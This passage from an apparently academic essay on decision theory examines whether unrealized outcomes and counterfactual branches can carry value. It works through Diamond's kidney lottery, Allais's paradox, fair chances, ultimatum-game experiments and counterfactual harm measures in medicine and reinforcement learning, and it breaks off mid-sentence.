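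Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, agrees with Broome that unfairness depends partly on what could have happened, but he treats it as a relation between outcomes, while Broome treats it as a property of a single outcome. He concedes that there is no conclusive argument for either approach and that the better one depends on the purpose of the model. On both approaches, Bob's getting the kidney is worth more if Ann could have got it. Broome's approach keeps the axioms, but it keeps trace-only utility only if the trace records how the hospital chose.

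### Allais's tickets and the feeling of regret

The economist Maurice Allais (1953) gave a second case, in which the chooser is the only person affected. In Bradley and Stefánsson's simplified version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The person first chooses between $L_1$ and $L_2$, and then between $L_3$ and $L_4$:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
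| $L_2$ | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| $L_3$ | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| $L_4$ | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

Many people choose $L_2$ over $L_1$ and $L_3$ over $L_4$. If utility depends only on the money, the two choices require

$$100\,u(2400) > u(0) + 33\,u(2500) + 66\,u(2400)$$
$$u(0) + 33\,u(2500) > 34\,u(2400)$$

Subtracting $66\,u(2400)$ from both sides of the first inequality gives $34\,u(2400) > u(0) + 33\,u(2500)$, which contradicts the second. As the table shows, the contradiction comes from tickets 35 to 100, which in each choice pay the same whichever lottery the person picks. With that column covered, $L_1$ looks the same as $L_3$, and $L_2$ the same as $L_4$. On Samuelson's reasoning, the covered column should make no difference to the person's choices.

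One explanation of the choices is regret. Someone who picks $L_1$ and draws ticket 1 gets nothing, and knows that $L_2$ would have paid £2,400 for certain. Someone who picks $L_3$ and gets nothing has much less to regret, because $L_4$ would also have paid nothing on 66 of the 67 tickets that give this result.

But people actually feel regret after the draw, so a trace that records feelings will contain it, and a trace-only utility function can score "nothing, with regret" below "nothing". Bradley and Stefánsson themselves describe regret as a bad feeling that comes from knowing one could have done better. When people avoid $L_1$ to spare themselves this feeling, their choice is therefore no evidence against ethical actualism, although it does show that they care about more than money.

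To separate the two motives, suppose the organizers offer a pill that prevents regret. Someone who would take the pill and switch to $L_1$ cared about the feeling. Someone who would still choose $L_2$ has a branch-dependent preference, because they think it is bad to end up with nothing when they could have taken £2,400, even if it does not hurt. We cannot tell from the ticket choices alone how many people have each motive. An actualist might also regard regret as a misplaced feeling that is still worth avoiding, just as someone who knows a spider is harmless may prefer a room without one.

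The kidney lottery is harder to explain away this way. The patient who does not get the kidney may die without learning how the hospital chose. If people still think the toss was better for that patient, their reason is not how the patient felt.

### Pairs of worlds

Bradley and Stefánsson wanted a theory that could represent both preferences and show what they have in common. They started from the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people value propositions such as "Bob gets the kidney". A proposition is a set of possible worlds, and its desirability is the average utility of those worlds, weighted by their probabilities.

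They replaced each world with a pair $\langle w, v \rangle$. Here $w$ is the actual world, and $v$ is the world that would have been actual under some supposition, for example that the coin had landed the other way. With several suppositions, the pair becomes a longer list. Utility and probability both apply to these combinations, and the desirability of a proposition $X$ is

$$Des(X) = \frac{\sum_{\omega \in X} u(\omega)\,p(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega \in X} p(\omega)}$$

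The pairs form a table with a row for each actual world and a column for each counterfactual one. "Bob gets the kidney" corresponds to a set of whole rows, and "Ann would have got it if the coin had landed tails" corresponds to a set of whole columns. Each cell can have its own utility, but an ethical actualist has to assign the same utility to every cell in a row.

Let $(X, Y_S)$ mean that $X$ is the case and that $Y$ would be the case if $S$ were. Diamond's preference then includes the ranking

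$$(\text{heads and Bob},\ \text{Ann}_{\text{tails}}) \succ (\text{heads and Bob},\ \text{Bob}_{\text{tails}})$$

In both cases the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails only in the better case. If the better case is worth 10 and the worse one 6, and the same numbers apply with the patients swapped, the toss is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 = 10$ and each outright gift is worth 6. Allais's preference has the same form, because winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if the safe choice would certainly have paid.

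Bradley and Stefánsson call the condition that rules out such rankings *preference actualism*. For any sets of worlds $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $C$ lies entirely within $A$, it requires

$$(C,\ B_{\text{not-}A}) \sim (C,\ \text{not-}B_{\text{not-}A})$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". Once $C$ has happened, $A$ is true, so a person who satisfies the condition does not care what would have happened if $A$ had been false.

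People can violate preference actualism and still be coherent by Jeffrey's standards. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved which preferences fit Jeffrey's theory. The main requirement is *averaging*, which says that a proposition cannot be better than the best way it could be true, or worse than the worst way. Bradley and Stefánsson constructed an example with five worlds that meets Bolker's requirements and violates preference actualism. Diamond's toss seemed to violate averaging, by being better than anything it could lead to, only because the list of results was incomplete.

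This shows that someone can hold branch-dependent preferences without contradiction, but not that anyone has good reason to hold them. Bradley and Stefánsson say their explanation is partial, since a full one would include a philosophical account of why counterfactuals can have moral value.

Stefánsson (2014) used the same framework in his doctoral thesis, *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation*, to construct an ethical theory he called *modal consequentialism*. Modal consequentialists, like all consequentialists, judge actions by the value of their outcomes, but unlike classical utilitarians, they let the value of an actual outcome depend on what could have been. Stefánsson (2015) argued in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* that this theory matches common intuitions about the fair distribution of chances better than classical decision theory does.

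### How separability differs from actualism

Samuelson argued that because only one side of a coin comes up, the two sides must contribute to value independently. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that he conflated ethical actualism with *separability*, the claim that the value of what would happen on heads does not depend on what would happen on tails. A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

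A supporter of Bob might award one point for each side of the coin on which Bob gets the kidney, whether or not that side comes up. Giving the kidney to Bob outright scores 2, the toss scores 1, and giving it to Ann scores 0. These values are separable, because tails contributes the same amount whatever would happen on heads. But the supporter isn't an actualist. If the coin lands tails and Ann gets the kidney, the supporter still awards a point because Bob would have got it on heads.

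Suppose an actualist is about to open one of two boxes and knows that exactly one of them contains a prize. She cares only about what she will actually find, but news about the other box still interests her, because if that box is empty, hers contains the prize. Learning both that her box would contain the prize and that the other would be empty is worth no more to her than learning either one alone, since each implies the other. If her preferences about what would happen were separable, the two values would add up. So those preferences are not separable, even though her values are actualist.

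Bradley and Stefánsson proved that expected utility needs both. They assumed *centring*, which means that if a supposition is in fact true, then what would happen under it is simply what does happen. Let $Y_i$ be what would happen under supposition $S_i$, where only one of the suppositions can be true. A desirability function then has the form of an expected utility exactly if three conditions hold:

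- The value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its parts: $Des(\langle Y_1, \ldots, Y_n \rangle) = \sum_i Des(Y_i)$
- If $S_i$ is false, it does not matter what would have happened under it: $Des(\text{not-}S_i,\ Y_i) = Des(\text{not-}S_i)$
- The probability that $Y_i$ would happen under $S_i$ does not depend on whether $S_i$ is true

The first condition is a form of separability, and the second is a form of actualism. So even someone fully convinced by Broome's question is not committed to maximizing expected utility.

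Bradley and Stefánsson use another consequence of the theorem against expected utility. The three conditions together imply that the facts carry no information about what would have happened otherwise. This is implausible as a requirement of rationality because, in the boxes example, anyone who finds one box empty should conclude that the other holds the prize.

This is a weaker argument against ethical actualism than against expected utility. In another of their examples, a diner learns that the kitchen at a rival restaurant is filthy. The two restaurants have the same owner, so the diner thinks less of the meal in front of her. She has violated a strong form of actualism, but only because the rival kitchen is evidence about her own. If the description of her meal already included any germs, the other kitchen would not matter to her. Bradley and Stefánsson call the corresponding condition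 *world actualism*:

$$u(\langle w, w_1, \ldots, w_n \rangle) = u(w)$$

An actualist can accept this condition for complete descriptions of the world and drop the stronger ones. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that limiting expected utility theory to complete descriptions only narrows the scope of their results, because the theory still needs the implausible independence conditions within that scope. They may be right, but an actualist need not defend expected utility theory. The difficult cases for an actualist are those like the kidney lottery, where the unrealized branch is not evidence of anything else people care about.

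### Sharing out chances

In his later work, Stefánsson treats a chance of survival as something a planner can share out more or less fairly. Suppose Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and Bogart about 67%, and they are alike in every other morally relevant way. A planner can raise one person's chance by ten percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same whichever person the planner helps, so a planner who looks only at expected results is indifferent. Stefánsson thinks the planner should help Ahmed, because Bogart is already more likely to live.

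In one mining accident case, a trapped miner will certainly die unless rescued, and would have a 98% chance of avoiding a fatal accident afterwards. For the same money, the mine could raise that chance for each of a hundred other miners from 98% to 98.98%. Both options add 0.98 to the expected number of survivors. Stefánsson would rescue the trapped miner, a conclusion he derives from his principle about chances and an assumption about how to add up small benefits.

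These judgments conflict with Savage's event-by-event rule, as Diamond's does. Stefánsson therefore offers a separate argument that social planners should not follow the rule. Ann enjoys risk and Bell dislikes it. The numbers give their lifetime well-being in two equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred plan | Ann 30, Bell 50 | Ann 70, Bell 50 |
| Dispreferred plan | Ann 50, Bell 30 | Ann 50, Bell 70 |

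Both women prefer the plan that gives Ann the gamble and Bell the certainty. In each state, though, the two plans differ only in which woman has which level of well-being, so an impartial planner must rank their results equally. The event-by-event rule then requires the planner to be indifferent between the plans, and so to ignore a preference that Ann and Bell share and that the planner could satisfy without making the result worse in any state.

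The argument gives planners a reason to respect people's attitudes to risk, but it gives less support to the idea that a chance has value even if it comes to nothing. If state 1 occurs, Ann ends up with 30 and Bell with 50. An actualist can say that this result is no better than the reverse and still agree that the planner should have given the women what they wanted. Stefánsson recognizes that the argument is logically independent of his principle about chances, but he argues that once the rule has one exception, it is hard to see why there should not be another for unequal chances.

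In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) asked which views about risk and inequality can plausibly accommodate the preference for a lottery. They found that few can, and that a theory in which utility depends on chances does best. Someone who thinks the preference is mistaken could take the same finding as a reason to give up the preference. Stefánsson notes that several philosophers, including David Wasserman and Shlomi Segall, argue that the fair lottery is no better than the outright gift.

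### Whether a chance is an actual fact

An actualist could accept the preference for the toss and deny that it is a counterexample. When the hospital tosses a coin, the coin and the staff who will abide by the result are as actual as the kidney. Similarly, the bolt was actually across the door all evening. A chair or a guard could have closed the same branch, but having no way out might itself be an actual property of the room, just as fragility is an actual property of a glass that never breaks.

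Bradley and Stefánsson's model makes it possible to see how much this reply achieves. Suppose that the actual facts always settle what would have happened. Each actual world $w$ then goes with only one counterfactual world, which one can write as $g(w)$. Any utility function on pairs can be rewritten as a function of the actual world alone:

$$u(\langle w, g(w) \rangle) = u^*(w)$$

This reply makes everyone a world actualist, including Diamond and the scorer who gave the locked evening a 6. It saves the claim that only the actual world matters by making that claim compatible with every possible view about locks and lotteries, so the reply gives no support to the scorer who gave both evenings a 10.

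People still disagree about why the toss matters. One way to explore this disagreement is to change the physical facts while keeping the branches the same, or the other way round. If the hospital replaces the coin with dice or a random number generator, most people who favour the toss will presumably be just as satisfied. But suppose the mint mistakenly made the coin with two heads, and nobody ever notices. The staff toss it in good faith and Bob gets the kidney, but Ann never had a chance. Someone who thinks this was as fair as an ordinary toss values the honest and impartial treatment that actually took place, while someone who thinks Ann missed out on something values the branch on which she would have won. The original kidney case does not distinguish these views, because an ordinary toss provides both impartial treatment and a branch on which Ann wins.

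Determinism causes a related difficulty. If the laws of physics and the movement of the thumb settle how a coin lands, then in one sense Ann could not have won even with an ordinary coin. Stefánsson thinks the case for equalizing chances is strongest when the chances are objective, so he relies on theories in which objective chances can exist in a deterministic world. On one family of these theories, named after David Hume, chances depend on the overall pattern of actual events. Ann's chance would then be an actual fact, but mostly about other coins on other days, so a record of that morning at the hospital would not contain it.

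The two explanations have much the same practical consequence for an agent that changes its world model. Suppose the new model records who got the kidney but not how the hospital chose. The model then leaves out something that matters to a person who values the toss as an actual fact about the hospital, and also to a person who values Ann's unrealized branch.

### What an open door is worth

The locked room raises the same questions about freedom. In 1979 the economist David Kreps analysed why people like to keep their options open when they do not yet know what they will want. In a simple version of his formula, a set of options $M$ is worth

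$$V(M) = \sum_s p(s) \max_{x \in M} U(x, s)$$

where $s$ is the mood the person turns out to be in, $p(s)$ is its probability, and $U(x, s)$ is the utility of option $x$ in that mood. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the resident will become restless. Staying in is worth 10 to a contented resident and 2 to a restless one, who would get 7 from going out. At noon the unlocked room is worth $0.9 \cdot 10 + 0.1 \cdot 7 = 9.7$ and the locked room $0.9 \cdot 10 + 0.1 \cdot 2 = 9.2$.

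The open door is worth half a unit in advance, only because the resident might use it. If the resident turns out to be contented, both evenings are worth 10. Kreps's formula therefore explains why an actualist would prefer a door that opens, but it gives no reason to rate the locked evening at 6.

Sen thought that options could also matter in themselves. In his example, a person who fasts may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the person who fasts could have eaten. The political philosopher Ian Carter likewise argues that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things it allows people to do. If the door leads only to a coal cellar that the resident would never want to visit, being able to open it is worth nothing on Kreps's formula but can still be worth something on Carter's view. Sen would probably give it little value, since he thought that the value of freedom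 depends partly on how good the options are.

The fasting example does not quite show that the locked evening deserves a lower score, because a person who fasts also decides not to eat, and that decision actually happens. The resident decides to stay on both evenings, just as Locke's man stayed voluntarily in his locked room. If what matters is making a choice, both evenings should score 10. Only someone who values having an alternative, separately from deciding against it, has a reason to give the locked evening a 6.

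The objections about regret and redescription can be raised here too. The locked room is a cleaner test than Allais's tickets because the resident never learns about the bolt and so feels no regret. A follower of Broome could list "reading in a room one can leave" as a separate outcome, but would first have to say why it is rational to prefer it to reading in a locked room.

The bolt does more than close a branch, because somebody slid it across without asking. To remove this complication, suppose instead that damp weather swells the door shut at seven and it dries out by eleven. A scorer who now raises the 6 to a 10 was objecting to what another person did, which is part of what actually happened. A scorer who keeps the 6 values having a way out. This version makes the choice between 10 and 6 clearest, but it also makes a 10 for both evenings easiest to accept.

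### Rejecting the same offer for different reasons

Economists have tested whether unrealized options influence what people do. In an *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used four versions of this game. In three of them, the proposer chose between two offers. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other was an equal split in one game, 2 for the proposer and 8 for the responder in another, and 10 for the proposer and nothing for the responder in the third. In the fourth game, the proposer could only offer the 8 and 2 split. Responders said in advance which offers they would accept.

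In every game, a responder who accepts the offer of 8 and 2 gets 2 and leaves the proposer with 8, and a responder who rejects it leaves both with nothing. A utility function that depends only on how much money each person ends up with must therefore imply the same choice in every game. But about 45% of responders rejected the offer when the proposer could have split the money equally, and only 9% did when the proposer's alternative was to keep all 10. Falk and colleagues concluded that economists should doubt their practice of defining an action's utility by its consequences alone, regardless of the alternatives.

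Two later experiments, each with 50 participants, found a similar pattern. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated the four games. Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, also told participants that in some rounds a computer chose the offer at random for the human proposer. The table shows how often responders rejected the offer of 8 and 2. The figures for Radke and colleagues average the rounds where a human chose and the rounds where a computer chose.

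| Proposer's alternative | Güney and Newell | Radke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for each | 60% | 47.3% |
| 2 for proposer, 8 for responder | 42% | 39.3% |
| 10 for proposer, 0 for responder | 18% | 18.6% |
| None | 14% | 22.3% |

The size of the effect varies between groups. Güney and Newell note that in another study almost 28% of responders rejected the offer when the alternative was a split of 10 and 0, about three times the rate that Falk and colleagues found. *Outcomes versus intentions*, a comparison of children, teenagers and university students, found that all three groups responded to the proposer's apparent intentions, but that the younger participants rejected unequal offers much more often.

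An actualist can easily explain most of this. A proposer who passes over an equal split reveals greed, which is an actual fact about the proposer. The computer rounds test this explanation, because an offer that a computer picks at random reveals nothing about anybody's motives. When the alternative was an equal split, Radke and colleagues found that responders rejected 52% of the unequal offers they thought a person had chosen and 42.5% of those they thought a computer had chosen. Intentions mattered, but many responders still turned down money because of an equal split that chance had passed over. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher reported in the working-paper version of *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour* that their results fit models that combine intentions with a concern for how the money is divided, but not models that use only one of them.

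Even the computer rounds do not show that responders value unrealized branches for their own sake. Responders may just be disappointed to miss out on 5, and disappointment, like regret, is an actual feeling. Rejecting an offer also differs from judging how good a finished history was.

The rates also don't show whether the respondents were being reasonable. Samuelson could have accepted all of these results and said that people often let one branch contaminate another when they should not. Mongin (2017) recommends that decision theorists revive an experimental method that might reveal more. In the 1970s, a few researchers following Allais asked people for the reasons behind their choices and drew conclusions about rationality from the answers.

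In the bargaining games, this could mean asking responders why they rejected an offer a computer had picked, and then explaining Samuelson's argument to them. A responder who says "I was annoyed" and decides to take the money after all has not defended a branch-dependent value. But if a responder understands the argument and still thinks that 2 is a worse result when it could have been 5, that branch-dependent value is at least a considered one. An actualist could still think this responder is mistaken, but would need a better reason than Samuelson's coin, which the responder has already rejected.

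## Whether preferences about unrealized outcomes are coherent and testable

Apart from Samuelson's argument, a branch-dependent value faces two practical objections. It might lead to incoherent choices, or depend on facts that no data could supply. Statisticians and computer scientists have recently debated both objections, mostly using examples from medicine, where many people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than to fail to save one.

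### Killing a patient and failing to save one

Suppose a doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it. Let $Y(1)$ be what happens to the patient with the drug and $Y(0)$ what happens without it, where 1 means survival and 0 means death. These are the patient's *potential outcomes*, and only one of them ever happens. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, examined a "do no harm" rule that scores the decision to give the drug as follows:

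| Without the drug, $Y(0)$ | With the drug, $Y(1)$ | Score for giving the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 0 |
| Dies | Survives | +0.5 |
| Survives | Dies | −1 |

A patient who takes the drug and dies could belong to the second row or the fourth. If the trace records only the treatment and the death, the two cases have the same trace but score 0 and −1. A *counterfactual utility* can depend on what would have happened under other actions, while a *standard utility* depends only on the action taken and its outcome.

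Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, brought the idea into machine learning. They compared two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and the second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, so an algorithm that maximizes survival is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues defined the harm $h$ of an action as the expected amount by which the patient would have been better off under a default action, which here is no treatment. The first treatment has a harm of 0. The second has a harm of $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, because half of the patients it kills would have died anyway. They proposed that an agent maximize

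$$V = U - \lambda h$$

where $U$ is the ordinary utility and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm.

An actualist could also prefer the first treatment, since dying from a drug and dying from a disease are different actual events. But they would object to every death caused by the second treatment, which kills 20% of patients. The measure of harm counts only the 10% who would otherwise have lived, so it depends on unrealized branches.

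Li, Wu and Shi (2026) later applied the idea to sequences of decisions in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They give an example with four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. Li and colleagues subtract a penalty for the harm rate from the outcome, then use a standard learning algorithm to find the best policy.

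### Two revolvers

Gelman and Mikhaeil argued that the "do no harm" scores can give absurd advice. Somebody has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but may switch to one with seven chambers. Each gun holds one bullet. If the results of the two guns are independent, then out of every 42 players, on average:

- 30 would survive with either gun
- 1 would die with either gun
- 6 would survive only with the seven-chamber gun
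- 5 would survive only with the six-chamber gun

The expected score for switching is

$$0.5 \cdot \tfrac{6}{42} - 1 \cdot \tfrac{5}{42} = -\tfrac{1}{21}$$

The rule therefore tells the player to keep the gun that kills one player in six, when the other kills one in seven.

Gelman and Mikhaeil called the rule incoherent and said it should be possible to construct a "money pump" or another scenario in which an incoherent rule gives nonsensical advice. A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave a person worse off. The two guns alone do not create a money pump. If the player starts with the seven-chamber gun, switching to six chambers scores $0.5 \cdot \tfrac{5}{42} - \tfrac{6}{42} = -\tfrac{1}{12}$. The player keeps whichever gun they start with, so nobody can profit by offering swaps, but the advice is still bad for anyone who only wants to live.

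The result also depends on the assumption of independence. Let $h$ be the probability that the seven-chamber gun would kill a player whom the six-chamber gun would spare. Switching raises the survival rate by $\tfrac{1}{42}$, so the probability that it saves a player must be $h + \tfrac{1}{42}$. The expected score is then

$$0.5\left(h + \tfrac{1}{42}\right) - h = \tfrac{1}{84} - \tfrac{h}{2}$$

If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, $h$ is $\tfrac{5}{42}$ and the score is $-\tfrac{1}{21}$. But suppose that every player whom the seven-chamber gun would kill would also have died with the other gun. Then $h$ is 0 and the score is $+\tfrac{1}{84}$, so the rule recommends switching, even though the survival rates have not changed.

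Gelman and Mikhaeil's own solution keeps the rule but treats each potential outcome as a chance of survival instead of a fixed result. Every player then has a $\tfrac{5}{6}$ chance with one gun and a $\tfrac{6}{7}$ chance with the other, and switching scores $0.5(\tfrac{6}{7} - \tfrac{5}{6}) = \tfrac{1}{84}$. They justify this by pointing out that the result depends on the spin, not on any trait of the player. They contrast roulette with a snakebite for which the current antidote fails in people with one genetic condition, a sixth of the population, and a new antidote fails in people with another, a seventh of the population. The probabilities are the same as in roulette, but particular people would die with the new antidote and survive with the old one. Gelman and Mikhaeil think that fixed outcomes, and therefore the advice not to switch, fit this case.

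The contrast raises the question of whether there is any fact about what the other gun would have done. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, argue that if the laws of physics involve chance, there is often no fact about what would have happened. On the standard view, something would have happened in different circumstances only if it happens in all the possible worlds with those circumstances that are nearest to the actual one. They imagine someone who dies at 20. In most of the nearest worlds where this person lives on, the extra years are worth 2, 4 or 6, but in one a freak quantum event causes lifelong agony, worth −10. It is then indeterminate whether dying left the person 6 worse off or 10 better off.

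If the same is true of the revolvers, the player has no fixed pair of outcomes to score, so averaging over the spin makes sense. Some philosophers, including Stefánsson according to Pitcovski and Peet, reply that one of these worlds is the nearest as a brute fact. Each player would then have a fixed pair of outcomes, even if nobody can know what it is, and someone who wants to avoid killing would have less reason to average.

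Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, object that the scores in the table do not determine how to average. The scores cover only death and survival, so extending them to probabilities requires a formula, and several fit. One that compares the two survival rates favors switching. Another, $0.5(1-y_0)y_1 - y_0(1-y_1)$, gives the same scores when $y_0$ and $y_1$ are 0 or 1, but with survival rates of $\tfrac{5}{6}$ and $\tfrac{6}{7}$ it gives $-\tfrac{1}{21}$ again.

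Koch and colleagues also argue that the original advice can be sensible in another setting. Suppose a judge can release people before trial or demand cash bail, and that $\tfrac{5}{6}$ of them would avoid rearrest if released and $\tfrac{6}{7}$ on bail. If each person's outcomes under the two options are independent, then of every 42 people, bail prevents the rearrest of 6 and causes the rearrest of 5. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might prefer release. But bail also places an actual burden on people, which makes the example less decisive. Koch and colleagues note that a standard utility with a large enough penalty for acting would also favour release.

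### A cycle among three treatments

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raised a different problem that arises with more than two options. They imagined three treatments for latent tuberculosis and ranked the possible results from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
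| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose. Trials of each treatment set limits on how many patients would gain, though they don't show which ones. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between a half and two thirds of patients, so the doctor switches. Weak antibiotics benefit between a half and two thirds compared with strong ones, so the doctor switches again. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Each switch followed the rule, yet the doctor has ended up with a treatment that is worse than no treatment by the same rule.

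Sawant and Stensrud instead propose assigning a utility to each result and comparing the averages. This always gives a consistent order, because each treatment gets a single number. If the utilities are just the ranks from 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5. Other utilities that preserve the ranking can put strong antibiotics first or last.

As Sawant and Stensrud point out, the cycle arises partly because the rule ignores how much each patient gains or loses, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. Their example therefore does not count equally against every counterfactual utility.

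### Axioms for potential outcomes

Koch and colleagues answered both charges by changing what the preferences are about. Gelman and Mikhaeil, like Sawant and Stensrud, looked for consistent preferences among distributions of *realized* outcomes, such as "survive with probability $\tfrac{6}{7}$". Koch and colleagues instead describe an option by the action $d$ and the full list of potential outcomes $(y_0, \ldots, y_{K-1})$, one for each of $K$ actions. Agents have preferences among probability distributions over these descriptions, which can also include a patient's recorded characteristics.

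The first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The agent can compare any two distributions, has no cycles, and does not let small enough changes in probability reverse a strict preference. The remaining one, independence, is close to Samuelson's axiom: an agent who prefers $p$ to $q$ must also prefer a mixture of $p$ with some third distribution to the same mixture of $q$. Koch and colleagues then consider two optional axioms, both for agents who compare two situations in which they take the same action with the same kind of patient:

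- **Axiom 5, irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes:** the agent is indifferent if the outcome of the chosen action has the same probabilities in both situations, whatever the other actions would have led to.
- **Axiom 6, irrelevance of counterfactual correlation:** the agent is indifferent if the outcome of every action, taken one at a time, has the same probabilities in both, however the outcomes combine in individual patients.

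Each of their three main theorems shows that preferences satisfy a particular set of axioms if and only if the agent ranks distributions by the expected value of a utility function with the form shown.

| Theorem | Axioms | Form of the utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | $\tilde u(d;\, y_0, \ldots, y_{K-1})$, any counterfactual utility |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | $u(d;\, y_d)$, a standard utility |
| 3 | 1 to 4 and 6 | $\sum_k u_k(d;\, y_k)$, an *additive* utility |

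Axiom 5 is a form of actualism. Axiom 6 is weaker because it lets an agent care about unrealized outcomes as long as each contributes separately. Bob's supporter in the earlier kidney example, who awarded a point for each side of the coin on which Bob would win, satisfies axiom 6 but violates axiom 5. Koch and colleagues use a utility of the same form, $y_0 + y_1$, to show that the two axioms differ.

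The first theorem shows that these preferences can be coherent, but coherence is an easy standard to meet. Koch and colleagues describe the theorem as an immediate application of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, which holds whatever the outcomes are. Including unrealized outcomes in the description makes the preferences consistent, much as Broome's redescription did for the kidney lottery. The theorem doesn't settle whether to have such preferences, and Koch and colleagues think statisticians should leave the choice of utility to the people making the decision.

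### Returning to realized outcomes

Someone choosing a tuberculosis treatment still wants to rank the three treatments. Koch and colleagues call the step from preferences about potential outcomes to preferences about realized outcomes a *projection*, and describe two kinds.

Under the *menu-dependent* projection, the agent specifies a utility and a joint distribution for each menu, covering only the outcomes of the options on it. Sawant and Stensrud's doctor does this for three menus of two treatments each, and the resulting choices form a cycle. Koch and colleagues reply that there is no cycle when each treatment is described together with its alternative, because "strong antibiotics when the alternative was nothing" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative was weak ones" are different items. They also show that, if the utility treats the two options on a menu symmetrically, pairwise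 choices among the treatments themselves are free of cycles for all possible joint distributions only if the utility has the form $u(y_d) + h(y_0, y_1)$, where swapping $y_0$ and $y_1$ leaves $h$ unchanged. Since $h$ is the same whichever option the agent picks, the agent chooses as it would with the standard utility $u$.

The *context-dependent* projection uses one utility and one joint distribution for all the options under consideration, whether or not they are on the current menu. Each option gets a single value, so cycles are impossible. For example, suppose each treatment earns a point for every other treatment it would have outdone in the same patient, and that the outcomes are independent:

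| Treatment | Expected points with all three in the context | Expected points without weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40/36 | 15/36 |
| Strong antibiotics | 36/36 | 21/36 |
| Weak antibiotics | 32/36 | |

With all three treatments in the context, the doctor should give no antibiotics, but if weak antibiotics had never existed, the doctor should give strong ones. The order of the two remaining options depends on a treatment the patient would not receive in either case. A person who values unrealized outcomes may accept this, since the existence of weak antibiotics changes what would otherwise have happened to the patient, but someone who wants to rank treatments only by what they do to patients will find it as strange as the cycle. The context-dependent projection can also violate independence when we consider only realized outcomes.

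Koch and colleagues treat Allais's paradox in the same way. They use a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested in 1979. Most people preferred a certain \$3,000 to an 80% chance of \$4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of \$4,000 to a 25% chance of \$3,000. The second pair of options is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so independence requires the same preference in both. For two independent lotteries, Koch and colleagues use a regret formula that the decision theorist David Bell proposed in 1982:

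$$\tilde u(d;\, y_0, y_1) = y_d + 1 - e^{-\lambda(y_d - y_{1-d})}$$

The penalty for missing out grows steeply with the amount missed. In the first pair, only the gambler risks getting nothing when the alternative would have paid. In the second pair, both choices carry that risk, but missing \$4,000 is much worse than missing \$3,000, so the formula favours the 20% chance. When $\lambda$ is at least 0.003, the formula matches both common choices. These choices do not violate independence when it is applied to the longer descriptions, because the parts that the two options were supposed to share now record which lottery the person chose, and so differ.

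The formula shows that one consistent counterfactual utility can produce the pattern, but not that people have that utility. At $\lambda = 0.003$, it makes getting nothing when the other lottery paid \$4,000 about as bad as losing \$163,000. People may instead be avoiding an actual feeling, as in the earlier discussion of regret.

### What a trial can reveal

The second objection is that nobody can calculate the expected value of most counterfactual utilities. A randomized trial shows how many patients survive with the drug and how many survive without it. Since no patient is in both arms of the trial, it does not show how many belong to the group who would survive *only* without the drug. Koch and colleagues quote Sarvet and Stensrud's complaint in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that basing public policy on such groups "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics".

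Some methods fill the gap with an assumption. Li and colleagues assume a correlation $\rho$ between a patient's outcomes under two treatments, which no data can reveal, and recommend trying a range of values. The estimated harm can depend heavily on $\rho$. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under either treatment, and surgery is better by 1 on average. By their formula, surgery harms about 1% of patients if $\rho$ is 0.9, 24% if it is 0, and 30% if it is −0.9. An outsider who wants to know how much harm an AI system expects to cause has a similar problem. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), the outsider can infer this only approximately from the system's behaviour.

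Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, worked out exactly which utilities avoid the problem. A quantity is *identifiable* if any two possible populations that would produce the same data also give it the same value. They assumed that patients with the same recorded characteristics receive each treatment with some probability, and that this probability does not depend on how they would respond. They proved that the difference in expected value between any two policies is then identifiable if and only if the utility has the form

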